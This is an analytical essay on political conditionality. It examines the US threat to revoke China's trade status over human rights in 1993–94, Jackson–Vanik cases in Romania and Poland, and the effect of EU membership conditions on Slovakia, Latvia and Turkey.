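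The Chinese government encouraged all this. When President Jiang Zemin met Clinton in Seattle in November 1993, he made a point of visiting a Boeing worker's family. At the same time, Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany was in Beijing with German executives, signing contracts worth $3.5 billion. The Los Angeles Times, in *China Knew U.S. Political Bottom Line*, interpreted the two events as a single message that only Washington put human rights conditions on trade and that China could buy elsewhere. In April 1994 a Chinese delegation toured the United States and signed contracts for more than $11 billion.

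Goldman's *Managing Policy Toward China Under Clinton* (1995), a RAND study based partly on confidential interviews in Congress and the executive branch, concluded that specific business pressure did not cause the reversal. It found that attitudes had shifted in the commercial, human rights and security camps alike. A remark by Robert Rubin, Clinton's chief economic adviser in the White House, supports this conclusion. Rubin told reporters that senior officials had agreed "from the beginning" that revocation made no sense, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Tony Lake* (1994). He didn't say when that was, but if he meant 1993, the lobbyists were pressing officials who already agreed with them, and the threat was empty from the start.

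Lobbying can also weaken a threat without changing any official's mind, because it shows the target how much withholding would hurt the supplier's own citizens.

### Beijing refuses

By the autumn of 1993 Washington was sending contradictory signals. In September Clinton adopted a policy of "comprehensive engagement", partly because officials feared that relations were worsening too fast for him to renew China's trade status. His administration also approved the sale of a supercomputer to China. In January 1994 Rubin publicly suggested separating trade from human rights, and Treasury Secretary Lloyd Bentsen hinted on a visit to China that the annual review might end. In late February Assistant Secretary of State John Shattuck went to Beijing to press for human rights and met China's best-known dissident, Wei Jingsheng, while a senior Commerce Department official was there promoting American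 exports. That week Lord assured Congress that Clinton would not renew without more progress.

In the two weeks before Secretary of State Warren Christopher arrived on March 11, the police rounded up at least 16 well-known dissidents, according to Time's *Farewell My Trade Status*. Premier Li Peng told Christopher that China would never accept the American concept of human rights. He said of the trade status that "China can live without it," and that the United States would lose its share of the Chinese market if it withdrew the status.

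The next morning Christopher spoke to about 200 members of the American Chamber of Commerce in Beijing and called his conditions "reasonable, narrow and clear", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., China Trade Embittered Words on Human Rights* (1994). The executives warned him that the policy could cost American business billions of dollars. Christopher later protested, in The Moscow Times' *China Gets the Message*, that Congress supported him, since 275 House members had signed a letter backing the policy on the eve of his trip. But the Chinese had also been listening to his colleagues in the cabinet.

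Besides disbelieving the threat, Li probably refused because tolerating dissent looked more dangerous that spring than it had a year earlier. Time reported that inflation in the big cities had reached 23%, that activists were circulating petitions for independent unions, and that the leadership feared an alliance of workers and intellectuals like Poland's Solidarity. The compliance cost, C, had therefore risen along with r, the chance of getting the reward anyway.

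On May 26 Clinton announced that China had not made overall significant progress but that he was renewing its status anyway. Future renewals would depend only on emigration. He kept the Tiananmen sanctions and banned imports of Chinese guns and ammunition, a trade worth about $200 million a year.

### What China conceded

Clinton judged that China had met the two mandatory conditions. It resolved the dozen or so outstanding emigration cases and signed a memorandum on inspecting suspected prison-labor sites. In the other areas, he said, China had stated its adherence to the Universal Declaration, supplied information about Tibetan prisoners and opened talks on the jamming of American broadcasts (*The President's News Conference*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1994).

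It also freed prisoners, often when the timing suited it. Xu Wenli, a veteran of the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, left prison on May 26, 1993, two days before Clinton's order. Dui Hua, an American group that works on behalf of Chinese prisoners, counts nine people who received some form of clemency out of 20 whose cases its founder raised that month. Not all nine are evidence of pressure, since the authorities had released some of them before he asked. Wei Jingsheng came out in September 1993, six months before the end of a 15-year sentence, but China was also hoping to win the 2000 Olympics that month. In April and May 1994 the government freed Wang Juntao and Chen Ziming, whom it had jailed as organizers of the 1989 protests. Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, said that Wang would still have been in prison without the executive order, and the timing of his release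 makes that easy to believe.

These concessions were easy for the government to make, and it could reverse some of them. The police had detained Wei again by the time Clinton renewed the status, and Chen was back in prison in June 1995.

Lord recalled that China made more progress on human rights in the first six months after the order than at any other time under Clinton, and that progress stopped when the economic agencies began "sabotaging" the policy. Human Rights Watch's *China and Tibet* gives a similar chronology. Arrests increased in March 1994, as American support for the conditions was visibly fading, talks with the Red Cross on prison visits stopped in April, and releases nearly stopped after May. This sequence is consistent with concessions depending on a believable threat. But the timing of the Olympic vote, the March session of China's parliament and the fifth anniversary of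 Tiananmen could also explain part of it.

### The argument over the decision

Clinton said the link had been useful but no longer was. No other country had joined the United States, and he thought any government would hesitate to do the right thing if every step looked like giving in to a foreign power. He also wanted China's help in stopping North Korea's nuclear program. He expected trade and contact to do more for human rights over time, as he believed they had in Taiwan and South Korea. China's later entry into the World Trade Organization, with permanent trade status, tested that expectation over a longer period.

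Lord's defense was less hopeful. He said that by May the government had only three choices. It could revoke the status, which would have hurt Chinese reformers, Hong Kong and Taiwan as well as American business. It could pretend that China had met the conditions, which would have been dishonest and destroyed American credibility. Or it could admit that the policy had failed and drop it, which he thought was embarrassing but clearly better.

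Human Rights Watch replied that Clinton had thrown away the last meaningful foreign pressure on China. It also said that the decision had no effect on China's policy toward North Korea. Lake had conceded on the day of the decision that the Chinese would decide about Korea according to their own interests. At a later congressional hearing, recorded in *China MFN*, Representative Chris Smith, a Republican, called the reversal a betrayal.

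Stapleton Roy, the ambassador in Beijing at the time, criticized the decision. He thought Washington should have accepted the limited progress as a success, renewed the status on that basis and used the following year to secure the further improvements that China was ready to make. Instead, it declared failure, gave up the link anyway and, in his view, got nothing the next year. Lord thought it naive to suppose that China had been ready to cooperate in any meaningful way.

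Pelosi and her allies proposed a smaller threat, which was to raise tariffs only on goods from the Chinese military and many goods from state-owned companies. This would have affected about $5 billion of trade. The House rejected the idea in August 1994 by 270 votes to 158. Carrying out this threat would have cost Americans less, so Beijing might have found it easier to believe. But customs officers would have struggled to tell which goods came from state firms, and China could still have retaliated against Boeing.

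The defenders have the better case about May 1994. By then Beijing did not believe the threat, and carrying it out would have imposed large costs for a doubtful benefit. Their case is weaker for the preceding year, because the government that issued the threat did much to discredit it.

### Romania: emigration without liberalization

In 1975 Romania became the first country to receive MFN status under the Jackson–Vanik waiver. Its ruler, Nicolae Ceaușescu, had refused to join the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and had maintained relations with Israel, and Washington wanted to reward his independence from Moscow. Each summer his government had to show Congress that it was letting people emigrate.

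The clearest test began in November 1982, when Romania decreed that emigrants must repay the cost of their education in hard currency, a tax like the one the Soviet Union had imposed in 1972. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced that Romania would lose its most-favored-nation status on June 30 if the tax stayed in force. Ceaușescu promised not to collect it, and Reagan renewed the status. Ceaușescu had good reason to think that Reagan meant the threat, because the United States traded little with Romania and no company like Boeing would lobby on his behalf.

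Romanians continued to emigrate, although applicants often lost their jobs and waited for years. Tariffs alone do not explain this, because West Germany was also paying Romania for each ethnic German it released. Life inside the country got worse. Ceaușescu cut food and heating to pay off foreign debt, his security police kept close watch on the population, and his planners demolished churches and much of old Bucharest. Because the American demand concerned emigration, he could meet it every year without loosening his control over those who stayed.

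By 1987 many in Congress thought that renewing Romania's most-favored-nation status each year made Ceaușescu look respectable. Both houses voted to suspend the status for six months, but the measure did not become law. In February 1988 Ceaușescu told Washington that he would no longer accept the status on Jackson–Vanik's terms, and it lapsed that July. Congress had begun to judge him on how he treated Romanians, and he preferred to give up the lower tariffs. He stayed in power until the revolution of December 1989.

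### Poland: a threat already carried out

Poland had held MFN status since 1960, outside the Jackson–Vanik procedure. In December 1981 General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law and interned thousands of members of Solidarity, the independent trade union. Reagan imposed sanctions and asked for an end to martial law, the release of the prisoners, and talks with Solidarity and the Catholic Church. When the Polish parliament banned Solidarity in October 1982, he also suspended Poland's MFN status. The ban was plainly the reason, but the legal ground he gave was that Poland had not met its import commitments under world trade rules.

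American lobbying worked differently here. Trade with Poland was small, and the AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, strongly supported Solidarity.

Reagan then lifted the sanctions in stages. Jaruzelski ended martial law in 1983 and declared an amnesty in 1984, after which Washington dropped its opposition to Polish membership of the International Monetary Fund. The police soon arrested more activists. In September 1986 the Polish government released nearly all the remaining political prisoners, and in February 1987 Reagan restored MFN status, even though Solidarity was still illegal and only two of his three demands had been met.

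American pressure probably had some influence on the amnesties. Poland was deep in debt and needed new credit on a scale that only Western governments and the institutions they controlled could supply. As in the Soviet case, credit probably mattered more than tariffs. But Jaruzelski had other reasons to release prisoners. The Church was pressing him, the underground opposition had survived repeated arrests, and after 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev was encouraging reform in Moscow. The deadlock between the government and the opposition, made worse by strikes in 1988, explains the talks that legalized Solidarity in April 1989 better than American pressure does, since Reagan had already restored Poland's tariff status by then.

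### The value of r in the three cases

Access to the American market was worth a great deal to China in the spring of 1994, so B in the formula (q − r) × B > C was very large. Suppose Beijing put its chance of renewal at 95% if it complied and 85% if it refused. The gap is 0.1, so complying is worthwhile only if B is more than ten times C. Freeing two sick prisoners passes that test because C is close to zero, but allowing open dissent easily fails it if rulers think it could bring them down. A threat that is only slightly believable can therefore still produce small concessions, which is roughly what Clinton got.

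In 1983, r was low for Romania and C was the revenue from a new tax, so Ceaușescu gave way. In 1988 he refused, even though r was still low and perhaps lower after the votes in Congress, because C had grown to include how he governed.

In Poland, Jaruzelski could judge r from Reagan's record. Reagan had withheld the status for more than four years, at little cost to Americans, and had shown by lifting other sanctions one at a time that partial compliance would bring partial relief. Both r and q were therefore easier for Jaruzelski to estimate than they ever were for Beijing. But Reagan could show that r was low only after the threat had failed to prevent the ban on Solidarity.

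## Why the offer of EU membership changed governments in central and eastern Europe

Clinton's threat to China was hard to believe because carrying it out would have hurt Americans. The European Union's threat to withhold membership in the 1990s was easier to believe, because it only meant leaving a country outside the Union, and most member governments were in no hurry to enlarge. The candidates worried instead about whether the Union would ever let them in.

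### From the Copenhagen promise to accession

For several years after 1989, western Europe offered the former communist countries aid and trade agreements but no promise of membership. Vachudova (2006), in *Democratization in Postcommunist Europe*, finds that outside pressure achieved little in this period. It encouraged governments that were already reforming but did not stop others from concentrating power.

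In Copenhagen in June 1993, the European Council promised these countries membership once they met its conditions, but it set no dates and did not explain how anyone would judge whether they had met them. The EU took four more years to build a procedure around the promise. In July 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published an opinion on each of the ten applicants in the region. The European Council (1997) set the order of the steps towards membership when it met in Luxembourg that December.

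A country had to meet the Copenhagen political criteria before the EU would open membership negotiations with it. EU leaders were less strict about the economic criteria and EU law, where they would take account of the direction in which a country was moving. A candidate could therefore start talks with weak banks and polluting power stations, but not with a government that defied its own constitutional court.

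From the end of 1998 the Commission reported regularly on every candidate, in practice once a year, and recommended whether to open talks with those still waiting. The Union also drew up an "accession partnership" with each country, listing what it had to do next and what money it could expect. Ministers could suspend the money if the country stopped meeting an essential condition. The sums in the European Parliament's *Agenda 2000* (1997), a summary of the Commission's plans, add up to about 3 billion ecus (the forerunner of the euro) a year from 2000 for all the candidates together.

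The next stage was called negotiation, but a candidate had to adopt the *acquis communautaire*, the whole body of existing EU law, and could bargain mainly over how long it took. Officials compared the country's laws with the acquis and then worked through it in chapters on subjects such as competition, farming and the environment. The Slovak Spectator's *Slovakia extended EU invitation* (1999) put the number of chapters at 29. Once the two sides had closed every chapter, they signed a treaty that every member state had to ratify.

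Eight formerly communist countries joined the EU on May 1, 2004: the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia. Bulgaria and Romania followed on January 1, 2007, after an extra check on their administrations that could have delayed their entry by a year.

### Why the offer was hard to turn down

Membership gave a country full access to the EU market, subsidies for its farmers and poorer regions, and a vote on EU rules. These were large benefits for a country like Slovakia. Its income per head was 41% of the EU average in 1997, and the Union already bought 41% of its exports, according to the Commission's opinion, reprinted in The Slovak Spectator's *European Union reports on Slovakia's candidacy for membership* (1997).

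EU membership also became more valuable to a country as its neighbors got closer to joining. Vachudova draws on work by the political scientist Walter Mattli, who showed that trade, investment and aid tend to move away from countries that stay outside a bloc and toward neighbors that join. A government that fell behind would lose factories to the country next door. Romania and China did not compete in this way over MFN status, since neither lost much if the other kept it.

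The Copenhagen criteria set vague requirements for candidates, such as "stability of institutions". The Commission's opinions and yearly reports made them much clearer by naming specific failings, such as a missing law on minority languages. On minority rights, the Commission relied largely on the Council of Europe and the High Commissioner on National Minorities of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Both had been giving governments similar advice for years, but now EU membership depended on following it.

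The reports were public, so opposition politicians could use them against a government that claimed to be leading the country into Europe. Investors read them too, and Vachudova notes that credit rating agencies adjusted their ratings in response.

The threat of exclusion was believable because the EU needed the candidates much less than they needed it. Slovakia's economy was tiny by EU standards, and no western European company had enough at stake there to campaign for it as Boeing had for China. At the Luxembourg summit in 1997, the EU did leave countries out, opening talks with five of the ten candidates and telling the other five to keep preparing.

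The same decision made the promise more believable, including to the countries that had to wait. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz point out that opening talks with a first group proved that the EU was serious about enlarging. Vachudova adds that the queue roughly followed merit, so a government that reformed could expect to move up. But she also thinks the EU was lenient with Romania and Bulgaria, and that its decision to admit eight countries at once in 2004 was political. Still, a government in Bratislava or Riga in 1998 could reasonably expect that complying would greatly improve its chance of membership.

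### Choosing cases where the EU met resistance

Poland and Hungary are weak evidence of the offer's effect, because they had begun to build democracies before the EU promised them anything. *Costs, Commitment and Compliance* (Schimmelfennig, Engert and Knobel, 2003) instead examines Latvia, Slovakia and Turkey, where governments had resisted what the EU wanted. Turkey's candidacy has been longer and less successful than the other two, which raises the question of whether the EU's promise was sincere.

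Within each country, the researchers tracked how successive governments responded to particular EU demands. They examined whether governments complied when the political risk was low, when they were themselves committed to the West, or when society pressed them to. Political risk mattered most. Governments complied when they could do so and stay in office, and refused when they relied on the practices the EU objected to in order to stay in power. Criticism and persuasion without a reward seldom moved a reluctant government.

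Studies like this can become circular, since a researcher can always infer from a government's refusal that it faced high political costs. Coalition arithmetic gives some independent evidence. If a small partner can bring the government down and has said it will do so over a certain law, the cost of that law is visible before the vote. The result also fits the wider research on all the eastern candidates. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier, reviewing that research, report that a government's own costs mattered for the political conditions, while clarity mattered more for the adoption of technical rules. Sedelmeier (2019), in *The European Union and democratization in Central and Southeastern Europe since 1989*, states as a general rule that the EU has less influence the more a government relies on undemocratic means to keep power.

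### Slovakia: the prime minister refuses

Vladimír Mečiar led Slovakia to independence from Czechoslovakia in 1993 and began his third term as prime minister after the elections of autumn 1994. His party, the Movement for a Democratic Slovakia, governed with a nationalist party and a small far-left one. The coalition took over the boards that supervised public broadcasting and kept the opposition off the committee that oversaw the secret service. It also sold state companies cheaply to its supporters.

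In August 1995 kidnappers seized the son of President Michal Kováč, Mečiar's chief rival, and left him in Austria. Investigators suspected the secret service. In December 1996 parliament expelled a deputy who had left Mečiar's party. In May 1997 the interior ministry sabotaged a referendum by leaving a question about direct presidential elections off the ballot papers.

Mečiar said he wanted Slovakia to join the EU, and he had submitted the application himself in June 1995. The EU formally protested about his conduct several times, and in July 1997 the Commission wrote that it had seen "no noticeable improvement". It said his government overstepped its constitutional powers, ignored the constitutional court, shut the opposition out of parliamentary oversight and used the police and secret services in worrying ways. It also wanted better treatment for the Hungarian minority, which was still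 waiting for a promised law on the use of its language.

Slovakia was a good candidate on economic grounds. Output had grown by 6.9% in 1996, inflation was low, and the Commission thought the country could meet the economic criteria in the medium term. But according to the European Parliament, it was the only one of the ten applicants to fail the political test. In December the European Council included the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland in the first group, so Slovaks could see their three closest partners going ahead without them. EPERN, a research network on European elections, calls the exclusion a personal failure for Mečiar, because the application had been his.

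Mečiar still did not give way. When Kováč's term ended in March 1998 and parliament could not agree on a successor, Mečiar took over some of the president's powers. He used them to cancel a second attempt at the referendum and to grant an amnesty that covered the kidnapping. In May, four months before the parliamentary elections, his majority changed the electoral law. According to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which sent observers, the new law banned joint lists and required each party in an alliance to win 5% of the vote by itself. The opposition consisted mostly of small parties that had planned to run together.

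The inequality (q − r) × B > C helps explain his refusal. Mečiar had little reason to doubt that Slovakia would advance if he complied, or that it would stay out if he didn't. But his coalition was held together by control of television, control of the secret service and cheap privatizations, and complying meant giving these up. It might also have exposed people close to him to prosecution. For Mečiar, these costs (C) outweighed the benefit of membership (B), even though that benefit was large for Slovakia.

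### The 1998 election and the reforms that followed

The model treats the target as a single government. Slovakia also had a possible alternative government, which would have given up almost nothing by complying because it did not depend on any of the practices the EU wanted to end. Hans van den Broek, the EU's external relations commissioner, kept the offer open to it. In the spring of 1998 he said that Slovakia would certainly join and that only the date was in question: "The answer is in the hands of the Slovak government."

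Vachudova describes two ways in which the offer strengthened oppositions before they won power. First, it gave parties that disagreed about most things a shared goal. The Slovak opposition included former communists, Christian democrats and politicians from the Hungarian minority. When these parties finally met with civic groups at a "Democratic Round Table", they agreed to satisfy all of the EU's requirements and try to return Slovakia to the group of leading candidates. Second, the offer gave ambitious politicians a reason to move toward positions the EU could accept, for example on minority rights. The EU also signalled which parties it would be willing to work with, which made a coalition with Mečiar less tempting.

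The opposition got around the new electoral law by turning alliances into parties: five opposition parties registered as one, and the Hungarian parties merged. Civic organizations ran a large campaign to get people to vote, and turnout rose to about 84%, from 76% in 1994. Abrahám's *1998 Election* gives more credit for Mečiar's defeat to these organizations than to the opposition's politicians. Eurozine's *The End of Illiberal Democracy in Slovakia?* similarly argues that the opposition parties could not lead the revival of civic life because the government had intimidated them and squeezed them out of state media.

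Mečiar's party came first in the election of September 25–26, 1998, with 27% of the vote. But four opposition parties together won more than 58% of the vote and 93 of the 150 seats (Nicholson 1998, *Opposition wins 93 of 150 seats*), enough to change the constitution. Their leaders began coalition talks within hours of the preliminary results, according to RFE/RL's *Slovakia* (1998).

Even Vachudova, who thinks highly of the EU's influence, does not claim that it was decisive in the defeat of Mečiar in this election or of similar governments elsewhere, and she assumes that most voters had more immediate reasons to want them out. Mečiar's party lost some of the support that had given it 35% of the vote in 1994, but it did not collapse. The biggest change since then was that its opponents could form a majority and none of them would govern with it. The offer of membership helped bring this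 about, but it had a larger effect on what the winners did next.

The new prime minister, Mikuláš Dzurinda, brought the Hungarian party into his government. In January 1999 parliament amended the constitution so that voters could elect the president directly, and in May they chose Rudolf Schuster over Mečiar. In July parliament passed a law on minority languages. That autumn the Commission concluded that Slovakia now met the political criteria, and in December the European Council (1999), meeting in Helsinki, invited it to negotiate. According to Hansard (2000), the record of the British parliament, talks began on February 15, 2000, less than seventeen months after the election that brought Dzurinda to power.

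The Helsinki leaders also promised that countries that started late could catch up with the first group if they had prepared well enough. Slovakia caught up and joined on the same day as its neighbors.

Dzurinda's coalition would probably have undone some of Mečiar's abuses without EU encouragement, since its members had been the victims. The language law is better evidence of EU influence. In 1997 the Commission had singled out the lack of such a law, and parliament passed one in time for the Commission's 1999 report. The Hungarian party, whose voters the law was meant to help, voted against it as too weak. If the other coalition parties had been legislating mainly to please their Hungarian partners, they would have written a stronger law.

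Mečiar's party, by then in opposition, eventually dropped its hostility to the EU too. By the 2002 election every major political group wanted to join, as did 81% of Slovaks, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *General elections in Slovakia* (2002). As before, Mečiar's party came first but found no partners to govern with.

### Latvia's citizenship law

In Latvia the offer led a sitting parliament to change its mind. After regaining independence in 1991, the country restored citizenship only to people who had been citizens before the Soviet annexation of 1940 and their descendants. That left about 700,000 residents, more than a quarter of the population, without citizenship or a vote in national elections. Most were Russian speakers who had moved there under Soviet rule, or their children. Many ethnic Latvians feared that these residents, if allowed to vote, would pull the country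 back toward Moscow.

Latvia's parliament passed a citizenship law in June 1994 that set tight annual quotas on naturalization. European organizations objected, including the Council of Europe, which Latvia hoped to join, and President Guntis Ulmanis sent the law back. Parliament replaced the quotas with "windows", a timetable for when different groups could apply. Young people born in Latvia could apply from 1996, but some of those born abroad would have to wait until 2003. Only a few thousand people a year became citizens.

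Max van der Stoel, the OSCE's High Commissioner on National Minorities, urged Latvia to abolish its naturalization windows and give citizenship to stateless children born there since independence. Parliament resisted for years. In 1997 the European Commission judged that Latvia met the political criteria for membership but asked it to speed up naturalization. That December the EU left Latvia out of the first group invited to membership talks, mainly for economic reasons, but included neighboring Estonia. In June 1998 parliament adopted both of van der Stoel's proposals. Nationalists collected enough signatures to force a referendum, and on October 3 voters upheld the changes by about 53% to 45%.

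Latvia is close to a before-and-after test, because the advice stayed much the same while the reward changed. Van der Stoel had pressed his advice for years with little to offer in return, and Latvia accepted it when EU membership seemed to depend on doing so. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz report the same pattern in earlier research on the region, which found that organizations such as the OSCE and the Council of Europe, with no large material rewards to give, could not overcome domestic opposition by themselves.

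But Russia also put economic pressure on Latvia in the spring of 1998, after police in Riga broke up a protest by mostly Russian-speaking pensioners. Latvia wanted to join NATO too, and the United States was giving it similar advice. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz acknowledge that EU conditions are often hard to separate from NATO's, because the two organizations asked for the same things at the same time. Latvia is therefore better evidence for the power of Western membership offers in general than for the power of the EU's offer alone.

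The demand was also fairly narrow, since the EU asked Latvia to make naturalization easier but did not insist that all noncitizens be naturalized. Applicants still had to pass tests in Latvian language and history, so the number of new voters would grow slowly, and no party in government expected to lose office because of them. Naturalizations rose from about 3,000 in 1997 to more than 12,000 in 1999. When Latvia joined the EU in 2004, nearly half a million residents still had no citizenship.

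### The statistical evidence

Schimmelfennig and Scholtz drew their 36 countries from eastern Europe, the former Soviet Union and the Mediterranean, for a total of 388 yearly observations. They measured democracy by the political rights score of Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries every year, and rescaled it from 0 (no democracy) to 6 (full democracy). They sorted the EU's offers by size (partnership, association or membership) and by their judgment of how credible the attached conditions were. Because political change often comes only after an election, they compared each year's offer with the democracy score four years later.

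The table gives two versions of the estimates, both in points on the seven-step scale. The pooled version compares all countries and years together, while the within-country version compares each country only with itself at other times. Both control for income, life expectancy, trade with the EU, a border with the EU and the share of democratic neighbors.

| Offer | Pooled | Within country |
|---|---|---|
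| Association, less credible | +1.7 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Association, credible | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| Membership, less credible | +3.1 | +1.1 |
| Membership, credible | +3.2 | +1.2 |

The pooled figure of more than three points is half the length of the scale, and it almost certainly overstates the effect of the offer. The baseline is countries to which the EU was offering nothing tangible, and in eastern Europe those observations come largely from the last years of communism, so some of the difference must be due to the fall of communism. The within-country figure of about 1.2 points is a safer guide. It is still substantial, roughly the difference between a country with seriously flawed elections and one that Freedom House rates just above it.

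Even this figure could be inflated if the EU made its offers to countries that were about to become more democratic anyway. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz partly addressed this by excluding the years in which Freedom House already rated a country "free". That cut the sample to 280 observations, and the effect of a membership offer remained strong. They also looked at year-to-year changes, and membership was the only EU offer associated with a significant improvement.

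The results on credibility are less clear. In the table, a credible membership offer has hardly more effect than a less credible one, which is hard to reconcile with the view that credibility matters most. Credibility made much more difference when the two researchers excluded the free countries, and also when they replaced political rights with civil liberties. In the civil liberties test, only the credible offer of membership had a significant effect. The most likely explanation is that countries already on their way to democracy did not need much convincing.

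*EU Democracy Promotion in the European Neighbourhood* (Schimmelfennig and Scholtz, 2008) found that the EU's conditions had strong effects on democracy when it offered membership and no reliable effects when it offered less. Economic development predicted democracy about as consistently as the membership offer did. Trade with the EU, on which advocates of unconditional engagement place some hope, did not predict democracy in most of the tests, though the paper lacked good data on other kinds of contact, such as travel and study abroad.

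### Would these countries have reformed anyway?

The main objection to this evidence is that the EU merely endorsed reforms the candidates would have made anyway. Their people wanted to rejoin Europe after four decades of Soviet domination, and the countries had already held free elections. Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia had elected reforming governments by the end of 1990, three years before the Copenhagen summit.

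For Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic the objection is mostly right, at least about the basic move to democracy, because the offer of membership is not needed to explain why they held free elections. Vachudova concedes that it is not very puzzling for liberal governments to adopt liberal policies. The EU did influence how those countries regulated banks and wrote environmental law, and the prospect of joining may have helped them persist with reform when it was painful.

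The objection is weaker for Slovakia and Latvia. Many Slovaks already wanted to join the EU in 1994, but Mečiar still returned to power. Most Latvian politicians wanted to join too, but they still kept hundreds of thousands of residents from voting. People can want membership without wanting to follow its rules, and the offer mattered because it made them choose between joining and ignoring the rules. The popularity of membership also helped the offer work, because a politician who got the country excluded might lose votes. That could not have happened if membership had come without conditions.

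Romania and Bulgaria add some support. Their former communists dominated politics for most of the early 1990s but lost elections in 1996 and 1997, and the governments that followed set out to meet the EU's terms. Romania's old ruling party won again in 2000 and continued with accession. Vachudova finds no wholesale reversal before accession in any of the countries she studied, even after such a comeback. By then, a government that changed course would have lost its place in the queue for membership and the confidence of foreign investors.

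Countries could get rid of such rulers without an offer of membership, however. Protesters in Georgia in 2003 and Ukraine in 2004 overturned rigged elections, and neither country had an offer from the EU. The case that the offer mattered is stronger for what new governments did in power, and how long they kept doing it, than for how they gained power.

The reply based on the hard cases applies only to countries that resembled them. In Slovakia the opposition could register parties, campaign and win, and the Commission described the country's elections as "free and fair". Mečiar bent the rules, but he left office when he lost. Had he been able to cancel the election or falsify the count, the opposition would never have had the chance to comply with the EU's conditions. The same limit applies to the statistics. The 280 observations that remain when free countries are excluded include many places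 like Mečiar's Slovakia, where elections were unfair in some ways but still decided who governed, and the EU made no credible membership offer to a firmly established dictatorship.

None of the countries where the offer worked was a consolidated autocracy or a rival great power. The EU had little success with autocrats. It enforced its conditions more strictly in Belarus than in the rest of the former Soviet Union, but President Alexander Lukashenko still increased his power. *European Neighborhood Policy* (Schimmelfennig 2005) counts Belarus among the failures of EU conditionality. The EU never offered Belarus membership, so it is unclear whether that larger reward would have persuaded Lukashenko to reform. But Mečiar, who had much less to lose, turned membership down.

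The successful candidates were also small compared with the EU and wanted to belong to it. Slovakia had 5.4 million people and Latvia fewer than 2.5 million. Even Poland, the largest, had fewer than 40 million. It sold most of its exports to the EU and was joining NATO, to which most EU members belonged.

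## Whether the promise to pay is believed: Turkey, the Western Balkans and Central Asia

Slovakia and Latvia changed their laws in the late 1990s and joined the EU in 2004. Every candidate has to reform first, and for years it runs the risk that the EU will not admit it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier call this time-inconsistency. The EU may be sincere when it offers membership but less willing to grant it when the time comes.

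A large reward doesn't remove this risk. Suppose membership is worth 100 to a government, it loses 50 by reforming, and it has no chance of getting in without reform. In the formula (q − r) × B > C, r is then zero, so the government complies only if it puts q, its chance of admission if it reforms, above 50%. It already fully believes that it will be excluded if it doesn't reform, so the EU gains nothing by repeating that threat.

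A high q is hard to reach because every member state has to ratify each accession treaty. If each of the 27 were 98% likely to ratify, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify is 58%. At 95% each, it is 25%. Governments influence one another, so the real odds are better than that, but one determined opponent is enough to keep a country out.

### Turkey's reforms from 1999 to 2005

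Turkey's association agreement of 1963 mentioned possible membership, and Turkey applied in 1987. EU leaders left it out of both groups of candidates at Luxembourg in 1997, but two years later, at Helsinki, they called it a candidate "destined to join the Union".

In October 2001 the Turkish parliament amended 34 articles of the constitution. In August 2002 it abolished the death penalty in peacetime and allowed broadcasts and private lessons in Kurdish. The abolition spared Abdullah Öcalan, leader of the Kurdish insurgent group PKK, whom a court had condemned to death in 1999. The nationalist party in the governing coalition voted against it.

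That December, EU leaders said they would open talks "without delay" if Turkey met the political criteria by the end of 2004. The Justice and Development Party (AKP) had just come to power, and over the next two years it reduced the generals' influence over civilian government, abolished the state security courts and passed a new criminal code. Talks opened on October 3, 2005.

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier credit both the offer and the change of government. Candidate status made membership more believable, and the AKP had its own reasons to restrain the army and the courts. The army had driven its Islamist predecessor from office in 1997, and the courts had then banned it. The AKP's compliance cost, C, was therefore low, and probably negative for some reforms, so the reforms of 2003 and 2004 are doubtful evidence of EU influence. The vote of August 2002 is better evidence, because a coalition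 without the AKP's motives took a step that divided it.

### Opposition inside the EU

Some European politicians objected to Turkey's membership because of things no reform could change, such as the country's size, location or mostly Muslim population. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a former French president and then chair of the convention on a European constitution, said in 2002 that Turkish entry would mean the end of the EU. Angela Merkel, who became German chancellor in 2005, preferred a "privileged partnership". Nicolas Sarkozy, elected president of France in 2007, said Turkey had no place in the Union and blocked several chapters of the talks. Objections like these lower q without giving the target any way to raise it.

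The EU also recorded its doubts in the 2005 negotiating framework, which described the talks as "open-ended" and allowed for permanent exceptions to the normal terms of membership. Austria and France said they would hold referendums on Turkey's accession. France then changed its constitution to require a referendum on every new member after Croatia, unless three-fifths of parliament voted to skip it.

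The Cyprus dispute gave opponents of Turkish membership a legal ground for delay. Turkish troops have held the north of the island since 1974. In April 2004 both communities voted on a United Nations reunification plan that the Turkish government supported. About 65% of Turkish Cypriots voted in favor and 76% of Greek Cypriots voted against. The Greek Cypriot government joined the EU a week later anyway, and from then on it could veto each step of Turkey's talks.

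The EU required Turkey to extend its customs union to Cyprus, which meant opening Turkish ports to Cypriot ships. Turkey signed the protocol but did not carry it out, saying the EU had not kept its own promise to end the economic isolation of the Turkish Cypriots. In December 2006 the EU froze eight chapters of the membership talks and said it would close none until Turkey complied. By 2017 about half the chapters were frozen, mostly because of Cypriot and French vetoes. Turkey has provisionally closed only one.

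The EU could fairly say that Turkey was breaking a clear obligation. But Turkish leaders had backed a settlement that the other side rejected, and that rejection hurt Turkey's application.

### Why Turkey turned back

Reform in Turkey slowed and became selective after 2005, and from about 2010 the government began to undo it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier consider Turkey the clearest case of declining credibility reducing the EU's influence, and they report that Turks increasingly accused the EU of double standards.

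The timing of the slowdown supports them. In 2005 the AKP still had reason to want outside protection. The army tried to keep the party's candidate out of the presidency in 2007, and in 2008 the constitutional court came within one vote of banning the party. If the AKP had pursued EU reforms only for protection against the old establishment, it should have kept pursuing them through those years. But other things had changed too. The PKK had resumed its insurgency in 2004, which made concessions to Kurds politically harder, and the government had just secured the opening of talks, the largest reward it could expect for a long time.

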